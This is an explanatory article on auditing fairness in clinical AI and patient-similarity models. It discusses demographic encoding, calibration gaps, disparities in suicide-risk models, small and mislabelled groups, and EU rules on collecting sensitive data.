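Some researchers argue that any attribute a model can recover is a hazard, because the model may exploit it. The largest body of evidence comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, for which Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray models. Models that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger gaps between age groups in how often they wrongly cleared ill patients (a correlation of 0.82). The correlation between how strongly models encoded sex and the gap between the sexes in missed collapsed lungs was 0.59.

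They also tested the models on data from other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. Choosing the models that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than choosing the models with the smallest gaps on the original data. Demographic structure can therefore matter even when it does no visible harm on the original data. A link between age and disease can change from one hospital to the next, and a model that encodes little about age is less able to rely on the old link.

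A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a general-purpose X-ray model's diagnoses with those of radiologists. The model detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, but its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. The researchers suggest that the model's encoding of demographics could explain these larger differences, but finding both in one model does not establish that the encoding caused them.

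Removing the information gives stronger evidence, but the results conflict. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports that erasing sex, race and age from models' internal numbers, as far as a linear method can, reduced underdiagnosis gaps between age groups. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use*, removing age and two heart conditions did not narrow the gaps between age groups or sexes, and removing race changed the average gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070.

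The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Erasure reduced gaps in error rates at a fixed threshold, whereas the study that found no improvement measured gaps in AUROC. If a classifier adds the same amount to the disease score of everyone over 60, their order within the group stays the same, so the group's AUROC does not change. But more of them cross the threshold, whether or not they are ill. Removing age could correct that error without changing the gap in AUROC.

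Retraining can also increase a model's reliance on information it already contains. Sharma trained an existing eye-image model further on the PAPILA dataset. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the correlation between its glaucoma scores and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger dataset with a weaker link between age and glaucoma, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15. A patient-similarity model also learns new similarities each time a hospital refits it to its own patients, so a demographic pattern that was harmless in the original data needs testing again.

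## If demographic groups do not structure the similarity, is the model fair?

The model is not necessarily fair. It can rate women as no more similar to each other than to men, give both groups the same scores and still be wrong about both. Suppose a clinic treats 100 women and 100 men. A model gives half of each group a 20% risk of an event and the other half a 40% risk, so the average is 30% for both genders. Two patients with the same predicted risk have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have 0.3, regardless of gender. The modularity score (Q) for gender is then −0.004. Shuffled labels would average −0.003, so an auditor would find no gender structure.

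Over the following year, 20 women and 40 men have the event.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Events | Actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 women | 20% | 5 | 10% | 10 points too high |
| 50 women | 40% | 15 | 30% | 10 points too high |
| 50 men | 20% | 15 | 30% | 10 points too low |
| 50 men | 40% | 25 | 50% | 10 points too low |

Forecasts are calibrated when predicted risks match actual rates, so that 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. The forecasts in this example are calibrated for the clinic as a whole, but they overstate women's risk by 10 points and understate men's by 10. If the clinic offers extra support to everyone with a predicted risk of 40%, it will reach 50 women and 50 men, which satisfies statistical parity, but it will miss 15 men and 5 women who go on to have the event.

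The lack of gender structure contributes to these errors. Men in this clinic have a higher risk than women with the same records, but the model pools the two groups and predicts their average risk. If it had rated men as more similar to one another than to women, their forecasts would have been closer to their actual rate. In a clinic with 170 women and 30 men and the same event rates, the average forecast would be 23%, which is 3 points too high for women and 17 points too low for men. Pooling therefore does the most harm to a small group whose risk differs from the majority's.

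*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of deaths in intensive care, found a milder version of this pattern. Its model had calibration gaps of +2.4 percentage points for 895 Black patients and −3.0 points for 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. The AUROCs for racial groups ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 and did not reflect these gaps, because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients.

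An auditor can check calibration directly by comparing predicted and actual rates in each group. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026), the ratio of actual to predicted events was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients. The ratio can be 1.00 even when predictions are wrong at particular levels of risk, because overestimates at some levels can cancel underestimates at others. The typical error at a given level of risk was somewhat larger for Black patients (0.015) than for the other groups (0.008 to 0.012).

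### Suicide-risk models by race, ethnicity and sex

The following studies show how much performance can vary between groups and how hard that variation can be to measure. None of them measured structure in a similarity graph, so they cannot show how often a low modularity score accompanies unequal performance.

Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes an early audit led by Yates Coley. The researchers used nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits to build two models that predict death by suicide within 90 days. In one model, the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk captured nearly half of the suicides among white patients but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

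Coley's group suggested that barriers to care leave less data about these patients, that clinicians diagnose and treat their mental illnesses less often, and that officials may record some of their suicides as accidents. Such misrecording would also distort the audit, which would count some correct warnings as false alarms.

Disparities vary between models and outcomes. A similar audit of a suicide-attempt model used at Kaiser Permanente in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparities. Healio (2023) reports that Papini and colleagues tested a model that predicts suicide attempts on 1.4 million visits in northern California. Its AUROC was 0.85 overall and varied little across racial and ethnic groups, although the rate of attempts ranged from 4.6 to 19.3 per 1,000 visits.

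More recent results are also mixed. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* (2026), which covers patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, found comparable error rates and calibration for Black and White patients. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* (2025), the cohort was 92% male, and one version of the main model had an AUROC of 0.616 for men and 0.556 for women.

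Some groups have too few events for a reliable comparison. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used more than 750,000 visits at a Massachusetts health system. In three of its four combinations of training and test setting, one racial group received positive predictions at less than 60% of another's rate. But the primary care test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, and the specialist mental health test data included only 12. With one such patient, the share of attempts a model catches can only be 0% or 100%. If it caught 6 of 12, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 21% to 79%.

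Earlier validation samples had similar gaps. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024) notes that one model's original validation reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients among 77,973. They accounted for 1.1% of visits in another model's sample. *Validation of a self-harm prediction model in black youth* (2026) tested a widely studied model on more than 380,000 Black young people and reports no known earlier study of how well such models worked for that group.

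### Brain-scan models before and after careful training

In *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) trained models to recognise Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism from brain scans. A basic neural network detected Alzheimer's with an AUROC of 0.924, but its accuracy differed between women and men and between age groups. Small samples did not fully explain these differences. For example, the network did worse for people over 80, who were not the smallest age group.

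The researchers then prepared the data more carefully and tuned the network's settings. Its AUROC for Alzheimer's stayed at 0.924, and the differences by sex, age and race were no longer statistically significant for any of the three diseases. Models with the same average accuracy can therefore have large or small differences between groups, and ordinary choices in training can affect the size of those differences.

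The researchers describe the improved models as unbiased, but the evidence for that is weaker. They compared groups using only five test sets, so even a large difference could fail to reach their 1% significance threshold. For Alzheimer's, the effect size for sex fell from 1.13 to 0.69, which is still above 0.4, the conventional cutoff for a large effect. An equivalence test would have been more informative.

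A model that predicts poorly for everyone can also easily pass a test that looks only for differences between groups. In the autism results, the carefully trained network's accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or age, but its AUROC was 0.565, barely better than chance.

### Close matches can still mislead

In the Norwegian spine-surgery study by Joakimsen and colleagues, the retrieval tool found about equally close matches for native and non-native speakers, yet the prediction tool underestimated non-native speakers' improvement. Both tools use the same 22 features, which do not include native language. The retrieval tool weights the features by how much they matter for prediction and accepts only matches within five years of age and five points on the disability scale. It found 50 such matches for 97% of test patients, though the matches were somewhat less close for younger patients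 with spinal stenosis.

Small distances mean that non-native speakers resemble their matches in the 22 features, such as pain, age and work status, but the matches' recoveries may still be a poor guide to how the non-native speakers will recover.

Joakimsen's group evaluated the retrieval tool by distance but did not report how well the matches' outcomes predicted each patient's outcome. If most of a non-native speaker's matches were native speakers, the tool would probably make the same error as the prediction model. The researchers could test this by averaging the 50 matches' outcomes for each patient, subtracting the patient's actual outcome and comparing the errors by native language. The test would still omit some of the people most likely to be affected, because the registry excludes patients whose language barriers prevented them from consenting.

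### EquiLense compares similar patients from different groups

*Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (Xu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes EquiLense, a tool that compares a model's predictions for similar patients. An auditor chooses the clinical features that should make patients comparable, such as age, other illnesses and type of surgery. EquiLense then finds pairs of patients who are almost identical in these features, with a cosine distance of at most 0.01 by default. It calculates the absolute difference between the two patients' predicted risks, then averages these differences for each pair of demographic groups to get the mean predicted probability difference (MPPD).

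The tested models were trained on the records of 59,047 surgical patients, all aged 50 or over. One model predicted delirium, acute confusion that affected 14.9% of patients after surgery. Its predictions for two clinically similar White patients differed by 0.074 on average, while its predictions for a White patient and a clinically similar Asian patient differed by 0.119. The gap of 0.045 suggests that the model treats White and Asian patients differently even when they are clinically similar.

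The gap does not show which group received the higher predictions, because MPPD uses absolute differences. It also may not correspond to a difference of 4.5 percentage points in real risk. The researchers added artificial delirium cases to the training data to balance the two outcomes, and Joakimsen's group cites evidence that such corrections can make models overestimate risk.

MPPD also cannot detect the problem in the invented clinic. If patients there with the same predicted risk also have the same clinical features, every matched pair has a difference of zero, both within and between genders. EquiLense compares predictions only with other predictions, so it cannot show that the predictions are too high for women and too low for men.

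This limitation affects how to interpret another result from the study. When the researchers removed race and ethnicity from the delirium model's inputs, MPPD fell for most pairs of groups while the AUROC hardly changed, which they took as an improvement in fairness. But a model without race has fewer ways to give different predictions to clinically similar patients, so MPPD will tend to fall whether or not the predictions become more accurate for each group. If Asian and White patients with the same recorded features have different risks of delirium, removing race could create the same kind of error as in the invented clinic.

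The researchers acknowledge that MPPD cannot distinguish bias from a clinically appropriate difference, and they recommend it for screening. Comparing predicted and actual rates in each group would complement MPPD.

### A global score can hide local separation

A low modularity score can also hide local group structure in the similarities. Peel, Delvenne and Lambiotte (2017), in *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks*, constructed five networks, each with 40 nodes of two types and 160 edges. In every network, 80 edges joined nodes of the same type and 80 joined nodes of different types, so the assortativity coefficient was 0. Mixing was uniform throughout one network, but in the other four it varied from one part of the network to another, and the variations cancelled out in the total.

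They calculated a separate score for each node to reveal this variation. They imagined a walker who moves along random edges but keeps returning to that node, and they gave more weight to the edges the walker crosses more often. The node's score shows how far the weighted share of same-type edges exceeds the share expected in the whole network. They averaged over different rates of return to cover both small and large neighbourhoods. The scores clustered around 0 in the evenly mixed network and formed several separate peaks in the others.

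They found similar variation among students on Facebook. At four US universities, the coefficient for sharing a dormitory was about 0.13, but the distributions of individual scores differed considerably. In all four, the highest scores belonged mainly to first-year students in communities loosely connected to the rest of the network.

Exact cancellation is unlikely in a patient graph built with a Gaussian kernel. If each patient's similarity to themselves is included, the product of the average similarities within two groups is at least the square of the average similarity between them. Q therefore cannot fall noticeably below zero when the groups are large, so a strongly negative score in one part of the graph cannot offset a positive score elsewhere.

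Dilution is a greater risk. Suppose 200 patients each have one of five illnesses, and each illness affects 20 women and 20 men. Patients with different illnesses have a similarity of 0.1. For four of the illnesses, any two patients with the same illness have a similarity of 0.5. For the fifth, the similarity is 0.9 between patients of the same gender and 0.1 between a woman and a man.

Among the 40 patients with the fifth illness, same-gender pairs are nine times as similar as mixed pairs. Across all patients, however, same-gender pairs are on average 1.17 times as similar, and Q for gender is only 0.037. The 1.17 ratio is below the limit of 1.22 from the earlier equivalence test example, so with precise enough data an auditor could conclude that gender has no important effect.

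A simple local check would find them. For each patient, the auditor divides the average similarity to patients of the same gender by the average similarity to patients of the other gender. This ratio is 0.98 for 160 patients and 2.5 for the remaining 40. Some patients will have high ratios by chance, especially in a small cohort, so the auditor should compare the highest ratios with the highest ones obtained after each shuffle of the gender labels.

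### Intersections and small groups

Testing attributes separately can miss patterns in their combinations. In an extreme invented case with 50 patients in each of four groups, younger women resemble older men, and younger men resemble older women. Two patients have a similarity of 0.8 if their groups are the same or resemble each other, and 0.2 otherwise. Gender and age each have a Q of −0.004, but the four combined groups have a Q of 0.15. Patients are on average twice as similar to members of their own combined group as to everyone else.

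Combined groups quickly become tiny. If 11 of 75 patients belong to a sexual minority, dividing them by gender and two age bands leaves fewer than three per group on average. Neither a modularity score nor a comparison of error rates is very informative for groups this small.

Calibration also becomes hard to test. In the clinic with 100 women and 100 men, the difference between event rates of 20% and 40% is about 3.2 standard errors. With groups of 64 and 11, the same difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so an auditor would probably miss it.

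Researchers often leave small groups out of fairness analyses. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, studied video interviews with 73 people and excluded groups with fewer than five members. They omitted two non-binary people from the gender analysis, and two Hispanic people and four in the category "other" from the race analysis. This avoids unreliable estimates, but the fairness scores do not apply to the people left out.

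Other researchers merge small groups. Josselyn and colleagues combined Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients with patients of unknown race. By our tally of the visits in their table, patients of unknown race account for 81% of this category in the primary care test data and 86% in the mental health data. We can therefore learn little about any of the three named groups from a result for the category.

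### Missing and inaccurate labels

An audit can test only recorded attributes, and patients whose attributes are missing may differ from the rest. The Hospitalist reports that suicide rates in Coley's study were highest among patients whose race or ethnicity was unrecorded, a group for whom the models also performed poorly. *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool* (2025), a study of extremely premature infants, found that its model overestimated the risk of death for infants of Black mothers. The mother's ethnicity was missing for 26% of the infants in its test data. An auditor who drops patients with missing attributes could miss an important disparity.

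Recorded labels may also mean something other than what the auditor assumes. Albert and Delano (2022) point out in *Sex Trouble* that the "sex" field in a health record could hold a patient's sex assigned at birth, gender identity or administrative gender, which is used for purposes such as billing. They cite a 2017 suicide-risk model that used "gender" as a predictor, although the hospital system that supplied the records began collecting gender identity only that year. This matters because transgender people have a considerably higher suicide risk. If the records do not identify them, a finding that gender does not structure similarity cannot apply to them.

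Random errors in the group labels push modularity (Q) towards zero. With two large, equal groups, if a share e of patients in each have the wrong label, Q is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². A true Q of 0.10 falls to 0.064 if 10% of labels are wrong and to 0.025 if 25% are wrong.

Errors in recorded sexual orientation are unlikely to be random, because patients choose whether to disclose it. Suppose half of the gay and bisexual patients in a study report that they are heterosexual. The similarity measured among those who disclosed may be accurate, but they may differ from those who did not in age or in how safe they feel with their clinicians. A permutation test cannot correct for this, because it shuffles the labels as recorded.

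### Which groups do healthcare audits examine?

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of group fairness in healthcare AI published between 2020 and 2024.

| Label | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Sex | 49 (67%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 (64%) |
| Age | 26 (36%) |
| Insurance | 6 (8%) |
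| Education | 5 (7%) |
| Income | 5 (7%) |

None of the studies examined disability, and the labels the review lists do not include sexual orientation. The suicide-risk study by Hang and colleagues included both education and sexual orientation, which most audits omit. The review searched one archive for papers that mention "bias mitigation", so it may have missed audits that use other terms.

The most relevant groups may not be demographic. The review cites a breast-screening system that performed equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for patients with certain imaging or tissue findings. Mahamadou's group also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford. They named 11 groups that might be at risk, including patients on dialysis, whose laboratory results fluctuate, and young Black athletes, whose normal heart tracings can resemble signs of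 disease. They also named people with limited English, a group that none of the 73 studies examined. The Norwegian results for non-native speakers suggest this omission matters.

Collecting more labels raises legal questions. EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnicity, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. That exception covers the system's developer, but an independent auditor would need another legal basis. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, so auditors should check the current text for who may use the exception and for which systems.

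### What a finding of no structure supports

If an equivalence test rules out an important difference in similarity, the auditor can conclude that the model does not mainly match patients with members of their own group. Forecasts for a minority patient then draw on other patients from each group roughly in proportion to the group's size. With groups of 64 and 11, about 86% of the data the model borrows from other patients to make a forecast for someone in the smaller group comes from the larger one. This borrowing helps only if the illness follows a similar course in both groups.

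The finding can also help explain a disparity in the predictions. If non-native speakers receive worse forecasts but language does not structure the similarity, separate pools of data are probably not the cause. The auditor can instead look for a missing input, inaccurate outcome records or a difference in how much data each group has. In a model like the one used for suicide risk, the auditor would also have to check the input kernel for hidden similarity.

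The earthmover result of Dwork and colleagues implies that two groups receive nearly the same average prediction if they have nearly the same distribution of positions in the model's space and the model gives similar predictions to patients in similar positions. A low Q alone does not establish that the distributions are nearly the same, because Q also depends on the kernel's width.

Equal average predictions for two groups can be accurate for both only if the groups have equal event rates. If the rates are 20% and 40%, any shared average prediction is wrong by at least 10 percentage points for at least one group.
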